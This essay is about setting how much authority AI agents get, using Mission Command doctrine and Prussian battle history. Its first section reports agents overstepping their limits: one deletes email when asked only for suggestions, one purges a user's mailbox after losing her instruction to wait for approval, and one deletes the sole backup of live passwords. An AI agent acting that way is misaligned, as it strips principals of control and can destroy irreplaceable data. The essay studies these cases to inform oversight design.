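# Matching delegated authority to demonstrated competence in autonomous AI agents

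## Authority, permission and competence in AI agents

An AI agent is an AI model with tools that let it act as well as answer. It can run code, change files, send messages or make payments on behalf of a principal, the person or organisation that grants it authority. Every principal has to decide what the agent may do without asking first. The aim is to match that freedom to the evidence of how well the agent does the work. This is hard, partly because "what the agent can do" can mean several different things. Armies have faced the same decision about human subordinates for much longer. Their most developed answer is Mission Command, in which commanders set out what to achieve and why, and leave subordinates to choose how within limits.

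The question has become pressing in 2026 because many more people now delegate work to agents, and the tasks they delegate are larger. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported that Codex, the company's agent for programming and office work, had more than 5 million weekly users in June. By October, Codex and a sister product, ChatGPT for Work, together had more than 40 million, according to 新浪科技's *Tibo的Codex翻盘记* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Sina. The later figure covers two products, so Codex alone may have grown by less than this comparison suggests. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found that the share of individual Codex users who had requested at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of the year. Some agents work overnight. Blahunka's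 *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting* (2026) describes a night in which agents built 11 features of a phone app over 14.6 hours, while a managing agent approved each plan and merged each finished feature into the app.

### How a model comes to act

A language model on its own produces text. The software around it, called the harness, gives it tools, memory and instructions and carries out its actions. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes how the two interact. The model reads its context, which consists of the instructions, documents and earlier results the harness has assembled, and writes a continuation. If that text contains a structured request to use a tool, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the context and lets the model continue. When people say that a model deleted a file, the model actually wrote a request to delete it,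 and the harness executed that request under somebody's login.

An agent's power over accounts and money comes from the credentials its harness can use, such as passwords, keys and card numbers. A weak model with a bank login can make payments that a much stronger model without one cannot. For this reason, Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, warn against ranking agents on a single scale of autonomy, because a stronger model, a richer harness, a longer task and access to a more consequential environment are separate changes, and none of them implies the others.

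*Inference after coding agents* (2026) explains that most people now use the word "agent" only for systems in which the model decides which steps to take and in what order. If a programmer has fixed the sequence in advance, the programmer has already made most of the decisions and there is little left to delegate.

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* illustrates the difference with an expense claim. A user asks Anthropic's agent, Claude, to submit the receipts from a business trip. Claude reads each photograph, extracts the vendor and amount, picks a category and files the claim. Then the expense system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap. No script covers this, so Claude might ask whether it should fetch the expense policy from the user's company's shared drive before trying again. The harness can restrict Claude at any of these steps, for example with an instruction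 to flag every expense above $100 or to submit a claim only after the user confirms it.

The harness shapes what the model sees and what it can do, so the two have to be judged together. Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a United Nations University report, cites an early demonstration in which developers put GPT-3.5, a 2022 model, into a loop that let it revise its own work. Its score on a set of programming problems rose from 48.1% to 95.1%. The model is long obsolete, but the lesson still holds. It also means that a new harness around the same model can make old records of an agent's performance unreliable.

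### One inbox, four questions

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) begins with a small case. Emily asks her agent to look through her work inbox and suggest which messages she could archive or delete. The agent returns a list of suggestions, but it has already archived several threads and deleted a handful of emails. Emily checks at once and finds that she has lost nothing she wanted, since the archived threads were unimportant and the deleted emails were promotions.

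Whether the agent did anything wrong depends on which of four questions one asks.

- Capability is what the agent can do at all, with its model and its tools. Emily's agent could delete email, and a single deletion is enough to prove it.
- Competence is how reliably the agent does a given kind of task well under the conditions in which it will work. Here the task is picking out messages that Emily can spare. The agent picked well, though a handful of messages is thin evidence.
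- Permission is what the technical system will let the agent do. The mail account accepted the deletions, so the agent had permission.
- Authority is what the principal has entitled the agent to decide and do without asking. Emily had entitled hers to read and to recommend.

The agent was capable, apparently competent and technically permitted, but it lacked authority. Zhang and colleagues call what it did an out-of-authorization action, which they count as a failure even if no harm follows. They take the idea from the law of agency, in which one person agrees to act on another's behalf and under the other's control. They argue that an agent that oversteps its authority weakens that control and creates an accountability problem when the user must answer for what the agent did.

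Emily might have said yes if the agent had asked. The episode showed her that it sorts promotional mail sensibly, but also that her instruction did not stop it, which is worrying because the next folder may contain contracts. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes a similar case, in which an agent purged the emails of the director of safety at Meta's superintelligence lab. By her account, the agent had condensed its conversation history and lost her instruction to wait for approval.

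People confuse capability and competence most easily, because a successful demonstration looks like proof of both. Suppose an agent completes a task correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent. Someone who watches it do the task once will probably see it succeed, but the chance that it gets 20 such tasks right in a row is 0.95^20, or about 36%. Zhu and Cai draw the general rule that a demonstration shows that something is feasible, but not how often it will work.

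Permission and authority also differ because access tends to come in coarse units. A login that lets an agent read an inbox will often let it delete emails too. Instructions can draw finer distinctions, but they are also vaguer. In older software, as Zhang and colleagues note, administrators specified exactly what each role could do, whereas an agent usually receives its authority in ordinary language. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, was told to clean up a folder of five files. Two were rubbish, two belonged to a project, and one was an old backup with the only copy of some live passwords. The agent deleted all five. Nobody had forbidden it to touch the backup, but a careful human assistant would have asked first.

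An agent can also have authority without permission. If a manager tells an agent to pay a bill but forgets to connect it to the bank, the work stops. That is a nuisance, but it is easier to notice than permission in excess of authority, which stays hidden until the agent uses it.

Several recent frameworks use only two terms. In *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, capability belongs to the machine, while permission depends on where it works, whom it serves and who oversees it. Being able to hand out medication does not entitle a robot to do so in a clinic. This distinction is sound, but with "permission" meaning entitlement, there is no word for what the software will actually let through. Emily's case needs a term for each. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) comes closer with its example of a research agent that has the tools to build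 a valid order to a stockbroker but whose authority excludes placing one.

### Two ways to get the match wrong

A principal sets an agent's authority according to demonstrated competence, the part of the agent's competence for which tests or supervised work provide evidence. Because the principal never observes competence directly, it can grant more or less authority than the agent's actual competence warrants.

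An agent whose authority exceeds its competence makes decisions that it does not reliably get right. How much damage this causes depends heavily on whether anyone can undo the action. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) contrasts drafting an email with sending it, and flagging a database entry with deleting the database. The skill involved may be much the same in each pair, but when the agent acts instead of recommending, no person checks its work first. *ARC* adds that an agent with more autonomy can go on making errors of judgment for longer before anybody notices, and concludes that a principal should require more evidence for each increase in autonomy.

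When an agent's competence exceeds its authority, some of its ability is wasted. People spend time approving actions that were fine, and the agent waits. Researchers call the accumulated gap a deployment overhang. Granting too little authority is probably the safer mistake for grave and irreversible actions, but for routine work it is less safe than it looks. Anthropic reports that when a task involves dozens of actions, users sometimes tune out the repeated requests for approval. A person who has clicked "approve" two hundred times without finding a fault will likely stop reading the requests or switch the setting to "always allow". An overly tight limit can therefore lead to an agent having wide freedom in practice without anyone having checked whether its competence justifies it.

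Excess authority is also easier to notice than excess caution, because it leaves visible damage such as a deleted folder or missing money. Excess caution makes work take longer than necessary, and people usually don't report that as an incident.

Competence alone does not determine how much authority an agent should have. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-step framework from the oil company ExxonMobil. Reviewers first grade what an agent can technically do, which sets a ceiling on its autonomy. They then choose a level at or below that ceiling by asking how bad a mistake would be, whether it could be reversed and who would be accountable for it. Zheng and colleagues compare this with employment, where a person fully able to do a job may still need approval. They also allow a weaker system to have more freedom than a stronger one if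 its task is tightly restricted. The first step is weak because its grades record which functions an agent has, such as planning or combining tools, and an agent can plan an open-ended piece of work and still do it badly. The ceiling is therefore too high for an agent that can do many things but not reliably.

### Why there is no single answer for one agent

An AI model's competence varies a great deal from task to task, so a high overall score is weak evidence about how well it will do a particular job. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models tested by METR, a nonprofit, kept improving quickly at work such as coding, where a computer can check the answer, but did worse where success is a matter of judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful.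 In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees, not even the two that lead its own index of general capability.

The stakes also vary, even when the agent's skill is the same. Zheng and colleagues point out that a principal can reverse an agent's faulty change to a code repository but not its faulty command to a chemical plant. *ARC* gives the example of a warehouse robot, which is not automatically fit to work at the same level of autonomy in a care home.

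A principal can sensibly ask whether a particular agent, in a particular harness, should do a particular kind of task without approval. Whether it can trust the agent in general is too broad a question to answer. Deciding how finely to divide tasks is difficult and probably has no general solution, because broad categories hide the cases in which the agent fails, while narrow ones contain too few examples for the principal to learn much from.

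### An agent that settles invoices

An example with numbers illustrates these distinctions. An imaginary company receives 1,000 invoices a month from its suppliers. Of these, 800 are for $500 or less, and a few of the remaining 200 are for tens of thousands of dollars. An AI agent reads each invoice, compares it with the order and the delivery record, and prepares a payment. A clerk needs about three minutes to check one payment. The company plans to extend the agent's authority in three stages.

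| Stage | What the agent may do without asking | What the clerk checks before money moves | Clerk's time per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Prepare all payments | All 1,000 | 50 hours |
| Paying small invoices | Pay the 800 invoices of $500 or less | The 200 larger ones | 10 hours |
| Paying all invoices | Pay all 1,000 | None | None |

The agent's capability is the same at every stage, since an agent that can fill in a payment correctly can also release it. The company decides separately what the agent is permitted to do. At the drafting stage, the company can give the agent a bank login that can't release money, or a full login with an instruction not to release any. The second arrangement is the same as the one with Emily's inbox, except that the agent has access to money.

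If the agent gets 99 payments in 100 right, it makes about ten mistakes a month, whichever of the three stages it is at. While the agent only drafts payments, the clerk has a chance to catch all ten. However, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that routine approval without real scrutiny protects little, and a clerk who has just passed 99 good drafts may not study the next one closely. Once the agent pays small invoices itself, about eight of the ten mistakes go out unchecked, if errors fall evenly across invoices. Even if all eight payments were entirely wrong and the company recovered nothing, it would lose at most $4,000 a month and save 40 hours of the clerk's time. At the last stage, the other two mistakes also go out unchecked, and either could be for any amount.

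The company could give the agent too much authority by letting it pay everything after one good month of drafts, or too little by keeping a clerk checking all 1,000 payments after years without a fault. The assumption that errors fall evenly may well be false too. Matching a routine bill to an order is a different task from noticing that a familiar supplier's bank details have changed because a fraudster sent the invoice. Hundreds of correct small payments to honest suppliers are almost no evidence that the agent can detect this kind of fraud.

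## How Mission Command sets a subordinate's freedom to act

Mission Command developed for generals who can't check each decision their subordinates make. A general whose units are fifty miles apart has to decide in advance how much each subordinate may settle alone, and write orders that remain useful after the situation they describe has changed. A company that gives its invoices to an agent doesn't face this constraint, because it can check every draft for as long as it likes.

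### From Jena to the current manual

The idea of mission command goes back to Napoleon's defeat of the Prussian army at Jena in 1806. The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019), a manual usually called ADP 6-0, describes the decades of reform that followed, in which Prussian officers had to work out how to command large armies over wide areas. They came to accept that a commander in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did and would respond better if he could act on what he knew.

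Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the general staff in 1857, held that no plan was reliable beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force. He therefore thought commanders should give an objective and only the most essential instructions. He also believed that a general who kept intervening spoiled his subordinates' work and took on more tasks than he could carry out.

Prussia applied the method in its wars against Denmark, Austria and France between 1864 and 1871, and codified it in its 1888 regulations. It became known as Auftragstaktik, or "mission tactics". The commander set a clear goal, a deadline and the resources, and the subordinate planned the rest. The army expected subordinates to adapt to what they saw, even if that meant going against earlier instructions.

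The German field manual of 1933, *Truppenführung* ("troop leadership"), kept this freedom, but an officer who changed his mission or did not carry it out had to report this, and he alone bore responsibility for the consequences. The manual also treated neglect and inaction as worse faults than choosing the wrong means. The American operations manual of 1941 has almost the same rule, under which inaction deserves "more severe censure than an error of judgment".

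Historians dispute how consistently the Germans practised any of this. The word Auftragstaktik is rare in their official manuals, and Daniel Hughes, a historian of the Prussian army, complained in the 1980s about how loosely American officers used German military history. The practice varied too. When Heinz Guderian's corps crossed the Meuse in May 1940, it used orders from an earlier war game almost unchanged. That is compatible with Auftragstaktik, because many units had to coordinate their actions. In December 1941 Hitler forbade his armies outside Moscow to retreat on their own judgment, which is much harder to reconcile with Auftragstaktik, and he dismissed Guderian, who had pulled troops back.

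After the Second World War the method spread to other Western armies. The West German army kept it from its founding in 1955, and the British Army adopted it in the 1980s. In the United States, field regulations of 1905 already told officers that an order should not "trespass on the province of the subordinate". According to the defence website War on the Rocks, Generals William DePuy and Donn Starry later drew their lessons from German forces that had fought outnumbered on the Eastern Front. *Emerging Disruptive Technologies And Mission Command Principles* (Berntsen, Hürlimann and Kern, 2026) reports that a 1993 manual defined commander's intent and required every soldier to know the intent of commanders two levels up, and that the term "mission command" entered Army doctrine in 2003.

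By 2012, when the U.S. Army published its manual *Mission Command*, it was using the term for too many things. *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine* (Stenson and Crisco, 2019) reports that the term covered a philosophy, a category of military work and the computer systems that supported it. The 2019 edition, which replaced the 2012 manual, brought back "command and control" as the general name for directing forces. Mission Command became the Army's approach to command and control, one that supports decisions by subordinates and decentralised execution "appropriate to the situation". Because of that qualification, no subordinate is entitled to a fixed amount of freedom.

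The 2019 edition still appears to be in force, since Berntsen and colleagues treated it as the Army's current statement in October 2026. The Army has issued newer doctrine on related matters, such as ADN 1-26. According to a video on DVIDS, the US military's media service, ADN 1-26 gives guidance on replacing one large command post with a network of smaller ones.

### Seven principles, with competence first

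The U.S. Army lists seven principles of mission command: competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. They depend on one another, and mostly on competence.

Soldiers acquire competence through training, education and experience. Commanders are supposed to assess it continually, both before and after they grant a subordinate freedom to act. They use the assessment to judge how far they can trust the subordinate to carry out an order independently at an acceptable level of risk.

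Mutual trust is the shared confidence that people are reliable and good at their tasks. It usually builds slowly through shared experience, and commanders and subordinates must both have it. Commanders delegate more to subordinates who have shown skill and judgment. Subordinates take more initiative when they believe the commander will back them if a reasonable decision turns out badly. In a large war, however, units that have never met may have to fight together at short notice. The Army tells commanders to assume a basic level of competence in such cases because the units share training and doctrine. Commanders then rely more on the training system than on anything they have seen the new unit do.

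Shared understanding covers the situation, the purpose of the operation and the obstacles to it. It goes out of date quickly, so people have to keep talking, and juniors have to feel free to contradict seniors. Commanders at different levels will still see things somewhat differently. The Army accepts this and asks them to agree on the outcome, but not necessarily on the method.

Commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end state, meant to guide subordinates when the plan no longer fits. Mission orders state the result to achieve and leave the method to the subordinate. Disciplined initiative means acting without orders when the situation has changed, in a way that serves the commander's intent and stays within its limits. The Army treats this as a duty, so a subordinate can fail in it by waiting for orders.

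Accepting risk is mainly the commander's job, and it includes accepting that some delegated decisions will be wrong. The Army distinguishes this from gambling, which it defines as risking the force without reasonable information about the likely outcome. It also warns commanders not to guard against every possible threat, because that uses up forces and time.

Commanders can learn how competent their subordinates are during training, when mistakes do less harm than in combat. The Army wants commanders to use mission orders in exercises, let subordinates find their own solutions, and step in only to prevent a serious problem. This gives subordinates practice and shows the commander what they can do. Commanders are also meant to accept responsibility for honest mistakes made in training.

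The Army's 2012 list had the other six principles, in slightly different words. The Army has said little publicly about why it added competence. In the new manual's summary of changes, it states only that it revised the principles, and Stenson and Crisco write that the new edition simplified them. The Army most likely added competence because readers could take the older list as an instruction to trust people and leave them alone. In a comment on an essay on a blog for Army officers, someone who refers to the 2019 manual's drafters as "we" says that they wanted to correct this laissez-faire reading.

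Officers who wrote about the change interpreted it similarly. Collins makes that comment in *The Commander's Intent in Mission Command*, which also calls competence arguably the foundation of the approach, because training builds trust and gives separated units something in common to fall back on. *A Rose by Any Other Name*, on the same blog, warns that empowering subordinates without assessing their abilities can be dangerous.

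There was also pressure to delegate more. War Room, a publication of the Army War College, recounts that General Stephen Townsend and two colleagues complained in April 2019 that bureaucracy at home bases was often at odds with the doctrine. Putting competence first may have helped with both problems, since it gives a cautious commander a reason to delegate once subordinates have shown their ability, and an overconfident one a reason to hold back. This is an inference from the timing and the text, as the Army did not give this explanation.

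### Choosing the degree of control

The default is generous. Commanders should allow the greatest freedom that is compatible with an acceptable level of risk in the particular situation. To find that level, the U.S. Army tells them to start with six "mission variables": the mission, the enemy, terrain and weather, the troops and support available, the time available, and civil considerations. It then adds ten others:

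- enemy disposition and capabilities
- how closely units must synchronise and integrate their actions
- constraints from higher headquarters
- the level of risk
- legal and ethical ambiguity
- rules of engagement
- unit cohesion
- the level of training
- the level of trust
- the level of shared understanding

Only the last four are about the subordinates themselves, so an excellent unit may work under tight control because its task requires it. The Army's examples of such tasks are breaching obstacles with several kinds of forces, landing troops by helicopter and crossing water. A unit pursuing a beaten enemy can have much more latitude because its movements depend less on the exact timing of others. The amount of control needed can also change within one operation. During an air assault, the flight and landing need precise timing, but the ground fighting afterwards needs a less detailed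 plan.

The list has no weights or scores, and the Army describes the choice as an art. This leaves a gap, because the considerations can conflict. When events are predictable, a headquarters can plan in detail. When they are changing quickly, the Army sees more need for decisions at lower levels, because people at the top cannot keep up. But unpredictable situations are often risky too, and high risk is normally a reason to keep control. A commander facing both has to judge whether a bad decision made on the spot is more dangerous than a good decision that arrives too late.

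Delegation is also a matter of degree. Commanders reserve some decisions for themselves from the start. They can lower the risk of the decisions they delegate by assigning fewer tasks or by supplying more information, people, equipment or time.

### The Air Force's version

The U.S. Air Force's *Mission Command* (AFDP 1-1, 2023) has six principles that closely match the Army's 2012 list. The *Air Force Doctrine Smart Book* (2026) still listed it as current doctrine in April. AFDP 1-1 treats competence as one of five attributes of a suitable culture, along with character, capability, cohesion and capacity, rather than as a principle. This makes little difference in practice, because the Air Force also bases trust and tolerance for risk on competence, and allows commanders to keep a decision when subordinates lack the ability, knowledge, information or awareness to make it.

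The services differ more in how they divide authority. Aircraft can affect a whole theatre of war, so the Air Force wants one air commander to balance the overall effort. That commander delegates planning and coordination to commanders at dispersed locations, who leave tactical decisions to the people closest to the fight. The Air Force calls this centralised command, distributed control and decentralised execution. Commanders should delegate control only to levels with enough staff, expertise, resources and communications to exercise it.

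The Air Force is also more explicit that Mission Command does not suit nuclear operations and certain cyber and space operations, where consistency is essential and the risk of mistakes is too great for a looser approach. Commanders may also keep authority to reduce strategic risk or preserve resources.

Keeping authority at headquarters can also do harm. The Air Force's example is Operation Linebacker II, the bombing of North Vietnam in December 1972. Strategic Air Command had organised itself to fight a nuclear war, and its headquarters in Nebraska planned most of the B-52 missions just as rigidly. It sent formations to Hanoi from the same direction and at the same altitude on successive attacks, and even prescribed how steeply crews should bank after releasing their bombs. The crews knew that the instructions were contributing to losses, but headquarters would not take their advice. North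 Vietnamese defences shot down or damaged 24 B-52s. The Air Force thinks that planning the missions in Guam or Thailand and giving crews more flexibility might have saved lives. Nobody can test that, and the case was chosen to make a point, but the explanation is plausible because the crews could see what was going wrong and had to rely on headquarters to change it.

The U.S. Air Force warns that subordinates with too little authority to do their job may be tempted to exceed their limits, while those with more authority than the situation requires may act chaotically and without coordination. It also warns against holding commanders accountable for things reasonably beyond their control, because they will protect themselves by withdrawing authority from even competent subordinates.

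### What a statement of intent contains

A statement of intent has to be short enough to remember. The U.S. Army suggests that anything longer than a brief paragraph is probably too long, and wants soldiers two levels down to understand the statement. Commanders write it themselves and, if they can, deliver it in person so that people can ask questions.

The purpose explains why the operation matters to the larger plan, beyond the immediate reason for the mission. For example, a unit may take a hill to watch a road, but the wider purpose may be to stop reinforcements from reaching a town. Key tasks are the significant things that the force as a whole, rather than any particular unit, must do to succeed, such as controlling a piece of ground. The end state describes the conditions that should exist when the operation is over, including the position of friendly forces in relation to the enemy,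 the terrain and the civilian population.

A task list, by contrast, specifies which actions to carry out. If one becomes impossible, people have no basis for choosing a substitute, and they may go on completing tasks that have become pointless. Someone who knows the purpose is to keep reinforcements out of the town can look for another place to block the road if the hill turns out to be unusable.

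The Army's historical example is a letter Ulysses S. Grant sent to William T. Sherman on 4 April 1864, during the American Civil War. Grant wanted all parts of the Union army to work together, "somewhat towards a common centre". Sherman was to move against the Confederate army under Joseph E. Johnston, break it up, push into enemy territory and damage the resources that supported the war. Grant did not prescribe a plan of campaign for this work. He left Sherman "free to execute it in your own way", but asked to see Sherman's plan as early as possible.

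By modern standards the letter has a clear purpose and clear key tasks but a vague end state, since Sherman was to go as far and do as much damage as he could. It worked as a statement of intent partly because the two men already understood each other well. In his reply of 10 April, Sherman promised not to let side issues draw him away from the main plan, and to keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant or Nathaniel Banks, another Union general. Grant could see from this that Sherman understood how his own campaign protected the others.

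Armies now call this kind of check a backbrief. Subordinates explain to their commander how they intend to carry out the mission, normally after they have had time to plan. The commander listens for a misunderstanding of the purpose, a forgotten limit or a clash with another unit's plan. Asking "Is that clear?" would find few of these, because people who have misunderstood an order usually believe they have understood it. A backbrief can also improve the order, because the subordinate may have noticed a problem the commander missed.

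A very short order can work when people share enough background. On 11 September 2001 Marshall Webb, then a lieutenant colonel, was on the east coast with seven Air Force helicopters. According to the U.S. Air Force, he and his crews acted for the next week on the words "go help Americans". They flew medical and rescue teams to the World Trade Center and the Pentagon, in coordination with the federal emergency agency, without asking for further guidance. The crews already knew how to do rescue work and whom to coordinate with, and the same order would have been a poor one for people without that knowledge.

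Most operations need a mission order as well as a statement of intent. The order follows the Army's standard five-part format: situation, mission, execution, sustainment (supplies and other support), and command and signal (who is in charge and how to communicate). It specifies who is to do what, where, when and above all why, with as few coordinating instructions as possible. Control measures mark some of the limits as lines and points on a map. A boundary, for instance, separates neighbouring units' areas, and a phase line lets a commander follow and coordinate their progress. Units can also use these markers to describe a change of plan quickly.

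An air wing in Turkey received an order of this type during the Gulf War of 1991. The order gave the wing three broad tasks: attack Iraq's northern air bases, tie down ground forces near the Turkish border, and strike nuclear, biological and chemical facilities in the north. The wing's commander, Brigadier General Lee Downer, had wide freedom to choose how to carry out these tasks, and the wing flew 50 to 60 combat sorties a day. But he could operate only in northern Iraq, and the headquarters above him kept authority over his operational plans and could assign him particular missions.

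### When a subordinate may depart from an order

In the U.S. Army's account of disciplined initiative, subordinates follow the order until they realise that it no longer suits the situation. For example, the enemy may have done something unexpected, a more serious threat may have appeared, or there may be an opportunity with a better chance of success than the original plan. Preferring another method is not enough reason to depart from one that the order specifies for coordination.

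Before taking a new action, subordinates should consider whether it would further the higher commander's intent and whether its benefits outweigh the risk of disrupting coordination with the rest of the operation. That risk is easy to underestimate, because a unit that advances early may win its own fight and still end up where friendly artillery is about to fire.

The subordinate's next step depends mainly on urgency. If there is time, the subordinate describes the new situation and recommends a course of action. The commander can then consider the effect on other units and arrange support. If the subordinate cannot reach the commander, or would lose a brief opportunity by waiting, the Army requires the subordinate to depart from the order. A subordinate who is unsure whether to ask or act should act, provided the action stays within the commander's intent. The subordinate must then report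 the new situation as soon as possible.

Sherman's campaign is an example of the slower route. By autumn 1864 he had taken Atlanta, but the Confederate army he had been fighting, now under John Bell Hood, was moving north towards Tennessee. Sherman wanted to leave part of his force to deal with Hood and march to the coast. Grant at first thought Sherman should destroy Hood's army before setting out. They debated this by telegraph, and Grant agreed to Sherman's plan in early November. The change was large, but there was time to discuss it, so Sherman did not have to decide alone.

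Winds of up to 40 knots scattered the paratroopers who landed in Sicily in July 1943 far from their drop zones. They knew they were supposed to form a buffer ahead of the American landing from the sea, so small groups cut communication lines, set up roadblocks and attacked whatever enemy positions they found. Some German reports put their strength at ten times the true figure. The Army's account draws on a popular military website and probably makes the episode tidier than it was, but it does show people abandoning nearly every detail of a plan while keeping its purpose.

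In an intermediate arrangement for ordinary work, subordinates report what they intend to do and then do it unless the commander refuses. This is faster than asking for approval because they don't need a reply to proceed, but the commander can still object.

The instruction to act when in doubt assumes considerable competence. The subordinate must judge both whether the plan has failed and whether the alternative falls within the commander's intent, and someone who gets the first judgment wrong may well get the second wrong too. The rule includes no check for such errors when the decision is made, so protection has to come beforehand, from training, assessment and the commander's choice of whom to trust.

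### A bridge that is down

In an invented example, a battalion commander orders a company of about 120 soldiers to capture a bridge during the night so that the rest of the brigade can cross a river in the morning.

| Part of the order | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Mission | Capture the road bridge by 5 a.m. so that the brigade can cross. |
| Purpose | Get the brigade over the river before the enemy can organise a defence on the far bank. |
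| Key tasks | Hold a crossing that can carry trucks. Keep the road leading to it open. |
| End state | By noon the brigade's vehicles are across, the battalion holds the crossing, and the townspeople are safe in their homes. |
| Limits | Stay within the battalion's boundaries. Do not pass the railway line 2 km beyond the river, where artillery will fire from 5 a.m. Do not fire on the hospital. |
| Coordination | Report when the crossing is secure. |

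At the backbrief, the company commander says she will take all her soldiers across the bridge and dig in on the far side. The battalion commander asks who will keep the approach road open. The company commander had thought the order was only about the bridge, and within a minute she corrects her plan by leaving one platoon behind.

At 3.30 a.m. the company reaches the river and finds that the middle of the bridge has collapsed. Scouts have seen a farm bridge 3 km upstream, inside the battalion's boundaries and apparently unguarded. Getting there will take about an hour in the dark, so the company must leave by 4 a.m. to meet the deadline.

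She therefore has half an hour to ask. If the radio works, she should report the collapse and recommend the farm bridge. The battalion commander may know something she doesn't, for example that engineers are already bringing a temporary bridge to the original site. If she cannot get through by 4 a.m., disciplined initiative requires her to decide.

The farm bridge serves the intent only if it can carry trucks, so she sends an engineer ahead to inspect it. The brigade will still drive to the road bridge, so she leaves a few soldiers there to redirect the vehicles and sends a messenger back to the battalion. With those precautions, she is free to abandon the bridge named in her mission, choose a new route and divide her company differently from the plan.

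She may not chase a retreating enemy unit across the railway line, even if the chase looks easy, because her task is to get the brigade over the river and her own side's artillery is about to fire into the area beyond the line. She also may not fire on the hospital, however urgent the crossing is, because the law of war and the rules of engagement apply whatever the commander's intent.

The decision would be harder if a better bridge were just inside the neighbouring battalion's area. If she can reach that battalion, she should agree the move with them. If she can't, she has to weigh the value of the crossing against the risk that they will mistake her company for the enemy, and competent officers could disagree about whether to cross.

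When the radio comes back, she reports that the road bridge is unusable and says where her company is, what the farm bridge can carry and what help she needs. She also makes clear that she no longer holds the place named in the order, because other units may still be relying on her to hold it. If the engineer was wrong and the farm bridge collapses, she must answer to the battalion commander for her decision. The battalion commander must also answer to the brigade for it, because a commander who delegates authority remains responsible for how it is used.

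## The record of delegated authority in war and in public service

Mission Command assumes that capable, well-informed subordinates do better when they can decide for themselves. Its supporters usually defend this assumption with stories about battles. Some of the best-known stories are inaccurate, and delegated decisions that ended badly get less attention than those that ended well. Public administration offers better evidence, including an experiment that gave more authority to randomly chosen officials.

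### Königgrätz, 1866

On 3 July 1866 Prussia defeated Austria at Königgrätz, in what is now the Czech Republic. The Crown Prince of Prussia had orders to march his Second Army to the battle, and he arrived in time to decide it. In the popular version, he heard the guns and marched without orders.

The Prussians had entered Austrian territory in separate armies. On the evening of 2 July Prince Friedrich Karl, who commanded the First Army, learned that a large Austrian force was just ahead of him. He decided to attack in the morning and asked the Crown Prince for help. The Crown Prince answered that his existing orders allowed him to send only one of his four corps and some cavalry.

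Meanwhile, Friedrich Karl's chief of staff had taken the news to the king's headquarters. Moltke concluded that the whole Austrian army was there and that the First Army could not beat it alone, so around midnight he ordered the entire Second Army to march. An aide rode more than 22 miles through the rainy night to deliver the order, and the Crown Prince acted on it at once. A second copy, sent by a slower route, might well have arrived too late.

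About 124,000 Prussians faced 206,000 Austrians until the Second Army came. The Prussian attack had stalled by 11 a.m., and early in the afternoon the king and his generals discussed a retreat. Headquarters could see that both armies were needed, and its decision rescued the Prussians. The Crown Prince would have kept most of the Second Army where it was, based on his own reading of his instructions.

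Initiative mattered more at lower levels. At 8 a.m. Constantin von Alvensleben, who led the advance guard of the Guard Corps, heard cannon fire and set off without waiting for orders. He told his corps commander he was leaving, and told the hard-pressed division ahead which village he would reach and when. He arrived there half an hour early.

Adolf von Bonin, who commanded another corps in the same army, had written permission to advance without waiting for his superior's orders. He waited for them, and his leading troops did not move until 9.30. They arrived just in time to help stop an Austrian counterattack. The king later gave Alvensleben Prussia's highest award for bravery. Bonin's caution is understandable, since the Austrians had beaten him less than a week before. Still, his case shows that a commander cannot create initiative just by granting permission.

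The Austrians also had a bold subordinate, the commander of IV Corps, who took up a position about 2,000 paces in front of his assigned one. His corps and its neighbour were drawn into a fight for a wood, and they were winning when the Austrian commander-in-chief, Ludwig von Benedek, ordered both corps back. The IV Corps commander asked to attack instead, but Benedek refused and repeated the order. By the time the two corps withdrew, the Crown Prince's guns were firing into their flank. Only one battalion was defending the village of Chlum, the key to the Austrian position, and Prussian guardsmen pushed through a gap in the line and took it.

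This officer saw a local opportunity and tried to take it, which admirers of Mission Command usually praise. His judgment of the fight in front of him was reasonable, but he did not know that another Prussian army was approaching from the side. Benedek, who gave the orders, had no definite report of that army until noon either, but obeying him would still have helped the Austrians.

### Steinmetz in 1870

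Karl Friedrich von Steinmetz had an excellent record as a general, having won three battles on three successive days as a corps commander in 1866. When Prussia went to war with France in 1870, he received command of the First Army at 73.

Moltke wanted the Second Army to hold the French in front while the First Army came round their flank. But Steinmetz marched the First Army straight towards the French, across roads reserved for the Second, cutting the Second's main body off from its leading units. On 6 August his troops met a French corps on high ground at Spicheren. Division commanders attacked at once, others marched towards the gunfire, and together they won. The Germans lost about 4,900 men and the French about 4,100, half of them prisoners. The victory wrecked Moltke's plan to trap the French near the border.

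Moltke responded by ruling that, from then on, only the king's headquarters could change the roads assigned to each army. Steinmetz tried to protect his independence by hiding the location of his own headquarters.

At Gravelotte on 18 August, Steinmetz sent his men across a ravine in repeated frontal attacks before the attack on the other flank had begun. The First Army lost about 4,300 men there, roughly twice the losses of the French troops facing it, and by evening parts of two corps had panicked. The attack on the other flank still won the battle for the Germans, but Steinmetz soon lost his command.

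He does not deserve all the blame. The king ordered a renewed advance that evening, and the Guard Corps, in the Second Army, lost about 8,000 of its 18,000 men in another frontal attack. French rifles outranged German ones, so attacking across open ground led to very heavy losses whoever ordered it.

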